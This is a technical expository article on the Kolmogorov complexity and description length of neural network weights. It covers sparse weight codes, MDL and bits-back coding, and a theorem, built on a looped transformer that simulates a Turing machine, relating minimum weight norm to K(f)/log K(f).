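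Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, treat networks with ReLUs in every layer. Doubling a function still multiplies its smallest sum of squares by 2^(2/L), apart from directions that carry no penalty. They also prove that for more than two layers, and with at least two inputs and two outputs, the functions whose smallest sum of squares is at most 1 do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two functions in the set can fall outside it. In four-layer linear networks, for example, the smallest sum of squares is 4 for the 2 × 2 matrix that passes on only the first input, and also for the one that passes on only the second. For their average, which passes on half of each input, it is 4 × 2 × √(1/2), or about 5.66.

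An L_p penalty with p below 1 has the same kind of non-convexity. Ongie and Parhi see their theorem as support for earlier experiments suggesting that no true norm can explain how deep networks generalise. But the theorem doesn't show that the deep ReLU network with the smallest penalty has the fewest non-zero weights. Fully connected linear networks have the same exponent, and with a single output, their fit with the smallest penalty is the one with the smallest L_2 norm, at any depth.

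## How many bits a weight costs

To convert the number of non-zero weights into a description length, we need to know how many bits each weight takes. A stored weight has an address, which identifies the two neurons it connects, and a value. If values are restricted to a fixed grid, each one takes the same small number of bits, so addresses make up most of the description of a large sparse network. Without this restriction, a single value can take any number of bits.

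### Listing the non-zero weights

The November 2026 version of Musat's proof contains a code for fixed-precision networks. The proof first removes neurons with no incoming connections, along with their outgoing weights. Removing a neuron can leave another without input, so this step repeats until every remaining neuron has at least one non-zero incoming weight. A network with N non-zero weights then has at most about N neurons, however many it had before pruning.

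The code then goes through the remaining neurons in order and gives the number of non-zero weights coming into each one. It then lists which neuron each of those weights comes from, followed by the values. Suppose a layer has eight inputs and three neurons. The first neuron uses inputs 2 and 7, the second uses input 7, and the third uses inputs 1, 4 and 5, so the counts are 2, 1 and 3. Writing each count as a run of ones followed by a zero gives 110, 10 and 1110, which is 9 bits. Each of the six input numbers takes 3 bits, or 18 in total. If the weights are ternary, each value is a sign that takes 1 bit, so the whole layer takes 33 bits.

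For N non-zero weights, the counts contain N ones and one zero per neuron, which is at most about 2N bits. A weight can come from at most about N neurons, so each position takes about log₂ N bits. Musat writes the values in unary, so a weight of 5δ becomes five ones and a zero, plus a sign. This is wasteful, but the length of each value has a limit that does not depend on N. The total is N log₂ N + O(N) bits, where O(N) means at most a constant times N.

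With a million non-zero weights, log₂ N is about 19.9, so the addresses take about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes. The counts add at most 2 million bits, and 8-bit values would add 8 million. These figures would be the same whether the network had ten million weights in total or a trillion, as long as the rest were zero. In the May 2026 version of the proof, each address gave the weight's layer, source neuron and target neuron separately, which took 3 log₂ N bits per weight, or about 60 million bits here. Going through the neurons in order makes it unnecessary to store the layer and target.

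The code gives an upper bound on K(θ), and the weights may have a much shorter description. For example, if every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is non-zero, the million values can be listed in order without addresses. Addresses are useful when most possible connections are absent. With 8-bit values and as many neurons as weights, the addresses take more bits than the values once there are more than 256 weights.

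### Information in the positions

No code can avoid the address bits in every case, because the position of a weight can itself carry information. Musat's May version shows this with permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. A permutation matrix with 1,024 rows has 1,024 non-zero weights, all equal to 1, so their values hold no information. But there are 1,024! such matrices, or about 2^8,769. There are too few short programs to describe them all, so fewer than half can have a description shorter than 8,768 bits. A typical one therefore takes about 8,770 bits, or 8.6 per weight. A plain list of column numbers takes 10 bits per weight because it doesn't use the fact that no column can occur twice.

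All these matrices have the same non-zero count and an L_p cost of 1,024 for every p. The count and the norm therefore can't distinguish the matrix with ones along the diagonal, which a one-line program of a few dozen bits can produce, from one that takes almost nine thousand bits.

Musat also describes a looped network that prints such a matrix digit by digit, row by row. The number of weights it needs is proportional to the number of rows, N, and only N of those weights depend on the permutation. The printed string typically has a complexity of about N log₂ N bits, so the logarithm in the bound is unavoidable for strings as well as for weights.

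According to Musat, the example would fail if the network printed the column numbers in binary, because converting a position into binary would take on the order of N log N weights. This seems to be a mistake. If N neurons represent the position, with only one of them on, the first binary digit is 1 when the active neuron is in the second half and 0 otherwise. Adding the second half to the first leaves half as many neurons, and repeating the process gives the remaining digits. For N = 1,024, this takes about 3,000 connections, against 5,120 if each neuron connects directly to its binary digits. The number of connections grows only in proportion to N, so the logarithm does not depend on the output format.

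### Weights with unlimited digits

The bound of N log₂ N + O(N) requires every value to fit into a constant number of bits. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) studied networks whose weights can be any real number. Their networks are recurrent, so the neurons' outputs feed back into the network at the next step. Each neuron sums its weighted inputs and clips the result to between 0 and 1. They proved that a network of about 1,000 such neurons can compute any yes-or-no function of binary strings, including functions that no program can compute, if one of its weights has the right value.

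That weight encodes a list of circuits, one for each input length. A circuit is an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and every yes-or-no function on inputs of a given length has a circuit that computes it. Siegelmann and Sontag write the circuits one after another using only the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and treat the endless sequence as the base-9 digits of a number between 0 and 1. Given an input of length n, the network reads digits from the weight until it has read the nth circuit, then simulates that circuit.

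Using only even digits lets the network read each digit exactly. If x is the weight, then 9x equals the first digit plus a remainder between 0 and 1, so it never falls strictly between 1 and 2, between 3 and 4, and so on. A neuron that computes 9x − 1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1 outputs exactly 0 if the digit is 0 and exactly 1 if it is 2 or more. Neurons that do the same with 9x − 3, 9x − 5 and 9x − 7 distinguish the remaining digits. Subtracting the digit from 9x leaves a number that contains the rest of the digits, which the network reads in the same way.

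This weight adds 1 to the non-zero count and at most 1 to any L_p cost. But when the function is not computable, its Kolmogorov complexity K is infinite, so neither the count nor the norm can bound K. Restricting the weights to rational numbers makes K finite, but the count and the norm still don't bound it. We could write a million random bits with the digits 0 and 2, add an 8 to mark the end, and store the result as a single fraction below 1. A fixed network could then print all million bits. Printing a billion bits would take the same number of weights and almost the same norm.

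*Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) classifies recurrent networks by the information in their weights. With whole-number weights, each neuron can only be 0 or 1, so a network of fixed size can do no more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory. With rational weights, it is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The paper also shows that between rational and arbitrary real weights there is an infinite hierarchy of classes, where weights of higher Kolmogorov complexity let a network compute more in the same time. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) gives similar results for networks whose weights change over time and for networks that make random choices.

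A network needs time to use all this information. Balcázar and colleagues cite a lemma that in T steps, only the first cT binary digits of the weights and neuron values affect the result, where c is a constant that depends on the network. For networks without loops, Maass (1997) showed in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* that rational numbers of limited length can replace any real weights if the activations are piecewise linear and the inputs are binary.

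On hardware, a weight can hold only as many bits as its number format allows, which is 16 for half precision. The size of the weight has little to do with how many of those bits it uses. Dividing a half-precision weight by 16 lowers its L_2 penalty by a factor of 256 but usually leaves all its significant digits intact.

### Short fractions

One solution is to count the digits directly. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) write each weight as a fraction and record its sign, numerator and denominator, using a prefix-free code for the two whole numbers. They compare 0.1 (1/10) with 0.02234 (1117/50,000). Suppose the code for a whole number has a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. Then 1 takes 3 bits and 10 (1010 in binary) takes 9, so 1/10 takes 13 bits with its sign. The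 other fraction takes 57 bits, because its numerator has 11 binary digits and its denominator has 16. Yet the L_2 penalty is about 20 times lower for 0.02234, because it is the smaller number.

With this code, a weight that stores a million random bits takes more than a million bits to describe, as it should. But a small change in the weight can change the length a lot. A weight of 0.1 takes 13 bits, while 0.1001, which is 1001/10,000, takes 51. The length has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best ones.

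### Gaussian codes and the L_2 norm

The lengths of other codes do vary smoothly with the weights, and one of these codes leads to weight decay. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who has a training set's inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, each rounded to a small tolerance t, and then the network's errors, so the receiver can work out the correct outputs. The two have agreed to encode the weights as if they came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

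An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for a value of probability P. Here the probability of a weight w is roughly t times the height of the bell curve at w, so its description length is

ln(σ√(2π)/t) + w²/(2σ²) nats,

where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If t, σ and the number of weights are all fixed, the first term is a constant. Minimising the length of the whole message then means minimising the squared errors plus an L_2 penalty. Hinton and van Camp saw the success of weight decay as support for this simple version of MDL.

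However, the constant term is often larger than the squared term. With σ = 0.1 and t = 0.001, the constant is about 8 bits, while the squared term adds 0.7 bits for a weight of 0.1 and 6.5 bits for a weight of 0.3. A weight of zero still takes about 8 bits, so a million extra zeros would lengthen the message by about 8 million bits without changing the L_2 norm. The code therefore makes sense for comparing networks of the same size, but it doesn't suit the minimum weight norm, which allows networks of every size and to which zeros add nothing.

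Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, make the stronger claim that the sum of squared weights approximates Kolmogorov complexity itself if the weights are normally distributed. They start from a theorem that the expected complexity per symbol of a string of independent random symbols approaches the entropy of the distribution, the average number of bits per symbol that the best code needs. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, they calculate an entropy of ½E[W²] plus a constant, where E[W²] is the average squared weight. They conclude that a model with N weights has a complexity of about (N/2)E[W²] plus a constant, and that reducing the squared weights therefore reduces the approximate complexity.

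But under their assumption, E[W²] is always 1, so the formula gives the same value for every network of a given size and there is nothing to minimise. Comparing networks with larger and smaller weights requires a standard deviation σ that can vary, and the entropy is then log₂(σ√(2πe)/t). With t = 0.001, this is 12.0 bits per weight for σ = 1, 11.0 bits for σ = 0.5 and 8.7 bits for σ = 0.1. Smaller weights take fewer bits, but the relationship is logarithmic. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the average squared weight by a factor of 100 but the complexity by only a little over a quarter.

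Apart from a constant, the sum of squared weights is their length under one fixed code, and any such code gives only an upper bound on K(θ). The bound can be very loose. In Schmidhuber's counting task, for example, a very short program can print the 100 equal weights. The theorem about entropy does not cover that case because the weights are not independent random draws, but the weights of a trained network need not be independent either. The argument is about K(θ), although Miller and colleagues write it as K(f).

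### Noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp objected that the fixed code gives every weight the same precision, which they called "a terrible waste of bits". If a weight could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 without noticeably changing the network's predictions, there is no reason to send it to three decimal places. They replaced each weight with a normal distribution Q, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_q, and made σ_q larger for weights that need less precision. The sender and receiver agree in advance on another distribution P, here with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_p.

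They send the noisy weights by a method called *bits-back coding*, which *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces to work by Wallace in 1990. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from Q, sends that value using the code for P, and then sends the network's errors. The receiver can work out all the correct outputs, repeat the training exactly, and arrive at the same Q. From Q and the value, the receiver can reconstruct the random bits. Those bits could have been another message, so they don't count towards the weight's code length.

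For example, take σ_p = 0.1, σ_q = 0.01, μ = 0 and a tolerance of 0.0001. On average, the precise value takes 11.3 bits to send and the receiver gets 8.7 bits back, so the net cost is 2.6 bits. Making the tolerance ten times finer adds 3.3 bits to both figures and leaves the net cost unchanged. In general, the expected net cost is

ln(σ_p/σ_q) + (σ_q² + μ²)/(2σ_p²) − 1/2 nats.

The table shows this cost in bits for several weights with σ_p = 0.1.

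| Mean μ | Noise σ_q | Squared mean | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 5.9 |

The number of bits a weight takes depends on its precision as well as its squared norm. Raising the mean from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.7 bits, while making a weight ten times more precise adds about 3.3. A weight of 0.1 that only needs to be roughly right therefore takes fewer bits than a weight that must be very close to zero. A weight that has no effect on the output can have the same distribution as P and take no bits.

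Adding noise to the weights makes the network's errors larger, so they take more bits to send. Training adjusts the mean and noise of each weight to minimise the total number of bits for the weights and errors. Hinton and van Camp could calculate the expected errors exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* later introduced a method that works for most networks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) found that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits for their parameters are counted.

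A single normal distribution is a poor choice for P when the weights form clusters. Suppose half the weights are close to 0, the other half are close to 1, and each has noise of 0.01. The best single normal distribution has a mean and standard deviation of about 0.5, and each weight then takes 5.6 bits. If P is instead an equal mixture of two narrow distributions around 0 and 1, a weight in either cluster takes 1 bit, which is just enough to identify its cluster. Hinton and van Camp suggested adjusting the mixture during training, so that the clusters and the weights move towards each other. They ignored the bits needed to send the mixture itself, which add little per weight when many weights share it.

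### Flat minima

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) also saves bits on precision, but without relying on a Gaussian assumption or a good choice of P. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight space where the error is roughly constant. Any point in the region is good enough, so the weights need only a rough description. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere in a range of width 2. If the error stays low across an interval of width 0.5, it takes 2 bits to specify the interval. If the interval is only 0.002 wide, it takes about 10. The paper's algorithm searches for a flat minimum.

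Flatness alone doesn't measure the simplicity of a function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the function, but it doubles the width of the acceptable interval for each incoming weight and halves it for the outgoing weight. If the neuron has ten incoming weights, the description becomes 9 bits shorter, and doubling again saves another 9 as long as the weights stay within the range. With the Gaussian cost, the saving eventually stops because μ² grows as the weights get larger. A useful code therefore needs to account for both the size and precision of the weights.

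The precision a weight needs also depends on the amount of data. In classical MDL theory, each parameter of a model fitted to n examples takes about ½ log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for a million examples. This assumes that the error grows with the square of the parameter's distance from its best value. The assumption often fails for neural networks, and statisticians call such models singular. If the error grows with the fourth power of the distance, the parameter can be less precise and takes only ¼ log₂ n bits, or 5 bits for a million examples. If the error doesn't depend on the parameter, it takes no bits. The *local learning coefficient* extends these fractions, ½, ¼ and 0, to a whole network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that singular models have a two-part code whose extra length, compared with an ideal code, depends on this coefficient as the amount of data grows.

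### A code that comes within a constant of K

All of these codes miss some patterns. If a network's weights were the digits of π in order, a short program could print them, but the fraction code and the Gaussian codes would describe them one at a time. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a code that captures every computable pattern in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

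They call a two-part code *universal* if its shortest description of any data set is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the two codes but not on the data. They prove that the shortest description under a universal code has length

min over f of K(f) − log₂ P(Y | X, f),

up to a constant, where X is the list of inputs and Y the list of correct answers. A code meets this standard if, for every computable function, at least one set of weights computes it and has a description no longer than K(f) plus a constant. Other sets of weights for the same function can be as expensive as we like.

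A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed input length cannot compute every function, so Shaw and colleagues consider a family of transformers of increasing size. Each one simulates a Turing machine for up to R_t steps with up to R_s cells of memory. The program z is stored in the trainable embeddings of R_s extra tokens placed before the input, and the remaining weights act as an interpreter that runs it. The simplest code gives probability 2^(−|z|) to the weights that contain program z, where |z| is the program's length, and probability zero to all other weights. Weights that contain z therefore take |z| bits to describe. This code is enough to prove that an *asymptotically optimal* family exists, meaning one whose shortest descriptions come within a constant of the ideal as the transformers grow. But gradient descent could not use it, since almost any change to the weights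 would make the description length infinite.

Their second construction uses noisy weights and mixtures of normal distributions, and gradient descent can reduce the number of bits it takes. The weights that hold the program fall into narrow clusters and take |z| bits in total. Weights in the unused part of the memory have distribution P, so they add no bits. All layers share the same weights, so the number of weights in the interpreter doesn't depend on how many steps it runs. The total is therefore |z| plus a constant.

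This code needs no addresses because the program's bits are in a fixed order, so a 10,000-bit program takes about 10,000 bits plus the constant. A sparse list that stored each of those bits in a separate non-zero weight would need about 133,000 bits for the addresses alone. Small weights also don't inherently take fewer bits in this code, since the clusters can be anywhere.

Shaw and colleagues then examine which features a more ordinary code needs to come close to this. The table gives their upper bounds on the number of bits needed to store a program, omitting additive constants.

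| Rounded weights | Prompt only as long as needed | Same weights in every layer | Bound on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | \|z\| + log₂ R_s |
| No | Yes | Yes | Constant × \|z\| + log₂ R_s |
| No | No | Yes | Constant × R_s |
| No | No | No | Constant × (R_s + R_t) |

For a 1,000-bit program and a transformer with room for a million cells, the bound is about 1,020 bits with all three features, but on the order of a million bits if the code also has to describe the unused cells. The bound also depends on where the program is stored. When Shaw and colleagues stored it in the network's internal weight matrices instead of the prompt, the matrices' width had to grow with the program's length, so the number of weights, and with it their bound, grew with the square of that length.

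These guarantees hold up to a constant that could be large, and they apply only to the best set of weights, which training may not find. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. They built one set of weights by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformers. These weights had a description length of about 870 bits and gave the right answer for every test string, including types of string that were not in the training data. Training that started from random weights and minimised the same description length reached about 2.8 million bits. The trained network answered all the training examples correctly but only 60.4% of the strings of new types, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training.

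To find out why, they studied a smaller network that only had to copy its input. Training from random weights again produced weights with a much longer description than the ones they had set by hand. One likely cause was that the mixture collapsed into a single broad distribution during training, while the hand-set weights fell into several narrow clusters.

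## Writing a program into the weights

A fixed-precision network with N non-zero weights has a description of about N log₂ N bits, so a function with no short program cannot have a small network. The converse doesn't follow from this. A function with a short program might still need an enormous network, and then a large minimum weight norm would not mean that the function was complex. Musat rules this out in the November 2026 version of the proof, with a method for turning any program into a network whose weights are few and small. Together, the two directions give a theorem. If the weights are multiples of δ and p is at least 1, then

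minimum of ‖θ‖_p^p ~ δ^p K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The minimum covers networks of every size that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. For ternary weights, δ is 1 and the right-hand side is K(f) / log₂ K(f), or about 50,000 when the shortest program for f is a million bits long.

### One block in a loop

The networks in the theorem are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its context, the sequence of symbols it is processing. A block of weights updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each position copies information from other positions. Then a small ReLU network updates each position's list separately, using the same weights at every position. An ordinary transformer applies a fixed number of different blocks, whereas a looped transformer applies one block repeatedly. *Monitoring latent reasoning in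 looped language models* (2026) studies eight looped language models and notes that several research groups have released looped models with 1 to 3.5 billion weights.

In Musat's model, the context begins with a start marker, the input and an end marker. Every pass through the block adds a blank position at the right end, so the memory grows as the network runs. After each pass, the network computes an emit signal and a halt signal from the numbers at the first position. It outputs a symbol when the emit signal is positive and stops when the halt signal is positive. The attention is *hard*, meaning each position copies only from the position with the highest score. Most transformers take a weighted average over all positions instead.

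### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a tape head on one of the cells, and a current state from a finite list. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule determines the symbol to write, the direction to move the head, and the next state. In Musat's simulation, each position in the context represents a cell. The list of numbers at that position records the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state.

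One pass through the block carries out one rule. Suppose the tape head is on the third cell in state A and reads a 1, and the rule is to write 0, move right and change to state B. Three attention operations first give every cell a copy of its left neighbour, its right neighbour and the cell with the tape head. One neuron fires only in a cell that has state A and symbol 1, which here is the third cell, and replaces the 1 with a 0. Another fires only in a cell whose left neighbour has state A and symbol 1, which here is the fourth cell, and places the tape head there in state B. Other neurons erase the old position and state. The leftmost cell has no left neighbour and copies itself instead, so an extra weight prevents a false detection there.

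The simulation needs four such neurons for each combination of state and symbol. One detects the combination in the cell itself, one in the left neighbour, one in the right neighbour, and one in the cell with the tape head, wherever that is. The first position uses the fourth kind of neuron to emit and halt. The tape cannot run out, because the tape head moves by at most one cell per pass and every pass adds a cell. The weights depend on the Turing machine but not on its input, so if the machine is universal, one fixed network can run any program on its tape.

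*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) had already shown that a transformer with a fixed number of weights at fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine, given a long enough context window. Earlier proofs needed more weights or higher precision for longer inputs. Li and Wang's transformer writes out its work as symbols and treats the window as a queue, removing the oldest symbol each time it adds a new one. The contents of the tape cycle through this queue, so a computation with t steps on s cells takes on the order of t × s symbols, whereas Musat's network takes one pass per step.

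### Storing bits in positions

The input contains only the function's argument, so the program itself must be in the weights. The simplest method uses one weight per bit. But specifying which of N possible addresses holds a non-zero weight takes about log₂ N bits, which suggests that the choice of address could store about that many bits of the program.

Musat stores the program in a square block of a weight matrix, with b rows and b columns. In this block, k entries equal δ and all the others are zero, so the information lies entirely in which entries are non-zero. For a program of n bits, the sizes are

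b = n/(log₂ n)² and k = n/(log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n),

rounded up. A larger block gives each weight more possible positions, so fewer weights can store the program. But the circuit that reads the block needs a number of weights proportional to b, and the total must be small compared with k. With these sizes, b is smaller than k by a factor of at least log₂ n, yet the block still has almost n/(log₂ n)³ entries for every stored weight. Each position then holds a little over log₂ n − 3 log₂ log₂ n bits when n is large. Musat's formula for k allows for slightly less than this, which leaves some room to spare.

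For example, suppose a 2 × 2 block has two stored weights. If we read the block row by row and write 1 for each δ, there are six possible patterns: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. The first four can stand for the two-bit programs 00, 01, 10 and 11. To store the program 10, we use 0110, which puts δ in the top right and bottom left entries.

The reading circuit has one counter for rows and one for columns. Each counter is a list of b numbers in which a single 1 marks the current place. Each row has a neuron that takes the entry in the current column, adds δ if its own row is current, then subtracts δ in every case. The table shows these sums before the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

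| Pass | Row | Column | Neuron for row 1 | Neuron for row 2 | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 + δ − δ = 0 | δ + 0 − δ = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | δ + δ − δ = δ | 0 + 0 − δ = −δ | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 0 − δ = −δ | δ + δ − δ = δ | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | δ + 0 − δ = 0 | 0 + δ − δ = 0 | 0 |

Only a stored weight in the current row and column produces a positive sum, so the neurons' outputs add up to δ for a 1 and zero for a 0.

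The counters have to move after each pass. The column counter uses one neuron per column, with three weights, to subtract the 1 from its own place and add it to the next. The row counter moves only when the column counter is in the last column, and checking this raises the number to five weights per row. The neurons in the table need three more per row, besides the stored weights. With a few weights for starting and stopping, Musat's total is k + 11b + 10, of which 9b + 9 have size 1 and the rest have size δ. The 2 × 2 block takes 34 weights to store two bits, much worse than one weight per bit. The method is efficient only when the block is large and k is much larger than b.

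### Running the stored program

While the circuit reads the block, the simulated Turing machine stays in a waiting state with its tape head on the first cell. The circuit reads one bit per pass, and an attention operation copies it to every position, but only the newest cell, at the right-hand end, stores it. The bit arrives as δ or 0, but the simulator uses ones and zeros, so the network sums 1/δ parallel copies of the signal, which is possible because 1/δ is a whole number.

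When the last bit is on the tape, the machine switches from the waiting state to its starting state. The tape then holds the input, a separator, a short header that gives the length n, and the stored pattern. A fixed program converts the pattern back into the original n bits and runs them on the input with the universal machine. The network outputs nothing until this stage, and then outputs exactly what the stored program outputs.

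The simulator and the conversion program are the same for every stored program, so they add only a constant to the L_p cost. The header adds on the order of log n. The L_p cost of the whole network is therefore δ^p k plus terms of order b and smaller, and its ratio to δ^p n/log₂ n tends to 1 as n grows.

### Why the two directions agree

The code for sparse networks gives the lower bound. Since K(f) is at most about N log₂ N, N must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f), and every non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the weight penalty. Applying the stored-block construction to the shortest program for f, which has length n = K(f), gives the upper bound.

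Both bounds use log₂ n bits per weight. Naming one entry of the block takes a row number and a column number, about 2 log₂ n bits in total. But all k! orderings of the k weights describe the same pattern, so ignoring the order saves about log₂ n bits per weight and leaves log₂ n. The sparse code makes the same saving by going through the neurons in order. A code that gave both ends of every connection in full would be twice as long, and the bounds would differ by a factor of two.

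The maximum weight size, M, does not appear in the theorem, although for any single network the non-zero count determines the L_p cost only to within a factor of (M/δ)^p. In Musat's construction, almost all the non-zero weights have the smallest possible size, δ, in the limit, so the L_p cost approaches δ^p per non-zero weight. Larger weights wouldn't help, because a weight's value can hold only a fixed number of bits, while its position holds more bits as the network grows. Neither direction of the theorem requires p to be at least 1, and the minimum non-zero count follows the same law without the factor δ^p.

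The factor δ^p matters when comparing networks on different grids. Halving δ divides the minimum L_2 cost by four in the limit, although the function and its Kolmogorov complexity stay the same.

### The version from May

The first version of Musat's proof, from May 2026, had a weaker result. It dealt with networks that print a fixed string s and showed that the smallest non-zero count N satisfies

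N ≤ K(s) + c and K(s) ≤ c′ N log₂ N + c′

for constants c and c′. With c′ close to 3, as in the code from that version, and ignoring the other constants, a string with a complexity of a million bits could need anywhere from about 23,000 to a million weights. The range widens as K grows, so this version didn't establish how fast the minimum increases.

The first inequality was loose because its construction stored one bit per weight. A signal that was on only during the first pass connected to each of n memory cells through one weight, set to +δ for a 1 and −δ for a 0. Since every cell had a weight, the positions of the weights held no information. For certain strings, the permutation matrices in the same paper stored about log₂ N bits in the position of each weight. The November version extends this to every program by first translating it into a pattern of positions. It also uses a narrower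 block. With a permutation matrix, which has only one non-zero weight in each row, the counters need at least as many weights as the permutation does, so the constants cannot match.

Another weakness of the May construction was that Musat had to add a special weight for each position in the program, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and so has no separate weight for each memory cell. The November network doesn't need these special weights, because it writes the bits one at a time into new cells and can use the same weights for all of them.

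### The same method in Turing machines

The idea of storing information in connections is much older. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), Chaitin asked how many states a Turing machine needs to print the hardest string of n bits. For a machine with M tape symbols (at least three), the answer is asymptotically n/((M − 1) log₂ n). Each rule specifies which of the machine's N states comes next, and this choice can hold about log₂ N bits.

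In Chaitin's construction, nearly all the states store data. Their rules jump into a section of about N/log₂ N states, each of which moves the tape by one cell and passes control to the next. Where the jump lands determines how many cells the tape moves, and a fixed set of further states converts that number into binary digits. A counting argument gives a lower bound with the same constant. The formula has M − 1 instead of M because renumbering the states doesn't change what the machine does, so one of the M state numbers in each row of the rule table holds no information.

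Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) used a similar method on a practical scale in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. They wanted a small machine that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove will run forever. The machine had to begin by writing a long program on its tape.

| Bits to write | States with one per bit | States with bits in the jumps |
|---|---|---|
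| 116 | 116 | 86 |
| 4,964 | 4,964 | 659 |
| 9,532 | 9,532 | 1,141 |
| 38,864 | 38,864 | 3,661 |

In the last row, 3,534 states store 11 bits each and another 127 decode them, for a total of about 1.4 times n/log₂ n. For a string of ten bits, the method saves five states but adds 69 for decoding. At 116 bits it already saves states overall, a much shorter length than Musat's construction needs.

### How soon the limit applies

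The theorem describes what happens as K(f) tends to infinity. The calculations below apply Musat's formulas to particular program lengths and are not results from the paper. The formulas don't work for short programs. At n = 65,536 (2^16), the block is 256 × 256 and has exactly as many entries as the program has bits. For somewhat shorter programs, such as one with 38,864 bits, the block has fewer entries than the program has bits, so it cannot hold the program. The number of stored weights per bit drops below one only at about n = 190,000.

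The next table is for ternary weights. It leaves out the fixed cost of the simulator.

| Program length n | Stored weights k | With reading circuit | n/log₂ n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 3.8 × 10^5 | 4.0 × 10^5 | 5.0 × 10^4 | 8.0 |
| 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^10 | 6.1 × 10^10 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.6 |
| 10^100 | 3.3 × 10^97 | 3.4 × 10^97 | 3.0 × 10^97 | 1.15 |

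At a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, the network is still more than twice as large as the limiting formula suggests.

Some of the excess comes from loose rounding in the proof. For a million-bit program and the same block, about 146,000 stored weights would be enough, instead of 380,000. With a wider block of about 4,250 rows, the total including the reading circuit falls to about 161,000. The sparse code implies that a typical million-bit program needs at least about 53,000 ternary weights, again ignoring constants. The true minimum is therefore somewhere between 53,000 and 161,000, a range that spans a factor of three.

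The fixed overhead could also be large. Yedidia and Aaronson's interpreter for a small programming language has 3,860 states and two symbols. Musat's method would need 30,880 neurons to simulate it, each with at least three incoming weights of size 1. That is more than 90,000 weights, not counting any for the program itself. For a million-bit program, this is nearly twice n/log₂ n. A better universal machine might reduce the overhead a lot.

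With smaller δ, the limit is reached only for much longer programs. The stored weights have size δ, but the reading circuit has about 9b weights of size 1, and its L_p cost exceeds that of the stored block until log₂ n is greater than about 9/δ^p. This threshold is 9 for ternary weights and about 147,000 for δ = 1/128 and p = 2, where the program would need about 2^147,000 bits. For a program of a trillion bits on that grid, the formula in the theorem gives an L_2 cost of about 1.5 million, but the reading circuit alone contributes about 5.7 billion.

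These figures are for one construction, and others may do better. For a million-bit program with δ = 1/128 and p = 2, Musat's block adds about 23 to the sum of squared weights, and its reading circuit adds about 22,700. If we instead stored one bit in every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 block, about half a million entries would be non-zero. That block would add about 31, but its narrower reading circuit would add only about 9,000. At this size, minimising the norm therefore favours the network with more non-zero weights, which stores its program less compactly, even though the two measures agree in the limit.

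Even when the limit is a good approximation, it cannot rank functions of nearly equal complexity. The theorem allows an error that grows with K(f), as long as the error grows more slowly than K(f). If the complexities of two functions differ by ten bits, for example, the simpler one could have the larger minimum norm, however complex both functions are.

### What the theorem assumes

Musat's theorem requires the weights to have constant precision, since a single real-valued weight could hold an entire program. It also requires unlimited memory and time. Reading the block takes one pass per entry, so a million-bit program needs about 6.3 million passes before it starts to run, and each pass lengthens the context. Limiting the context would exclude functions whose programs need too much memory, even if those programs are short. Li and Wang prove that a transformer of fixed size with a window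 proportional to s can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s.

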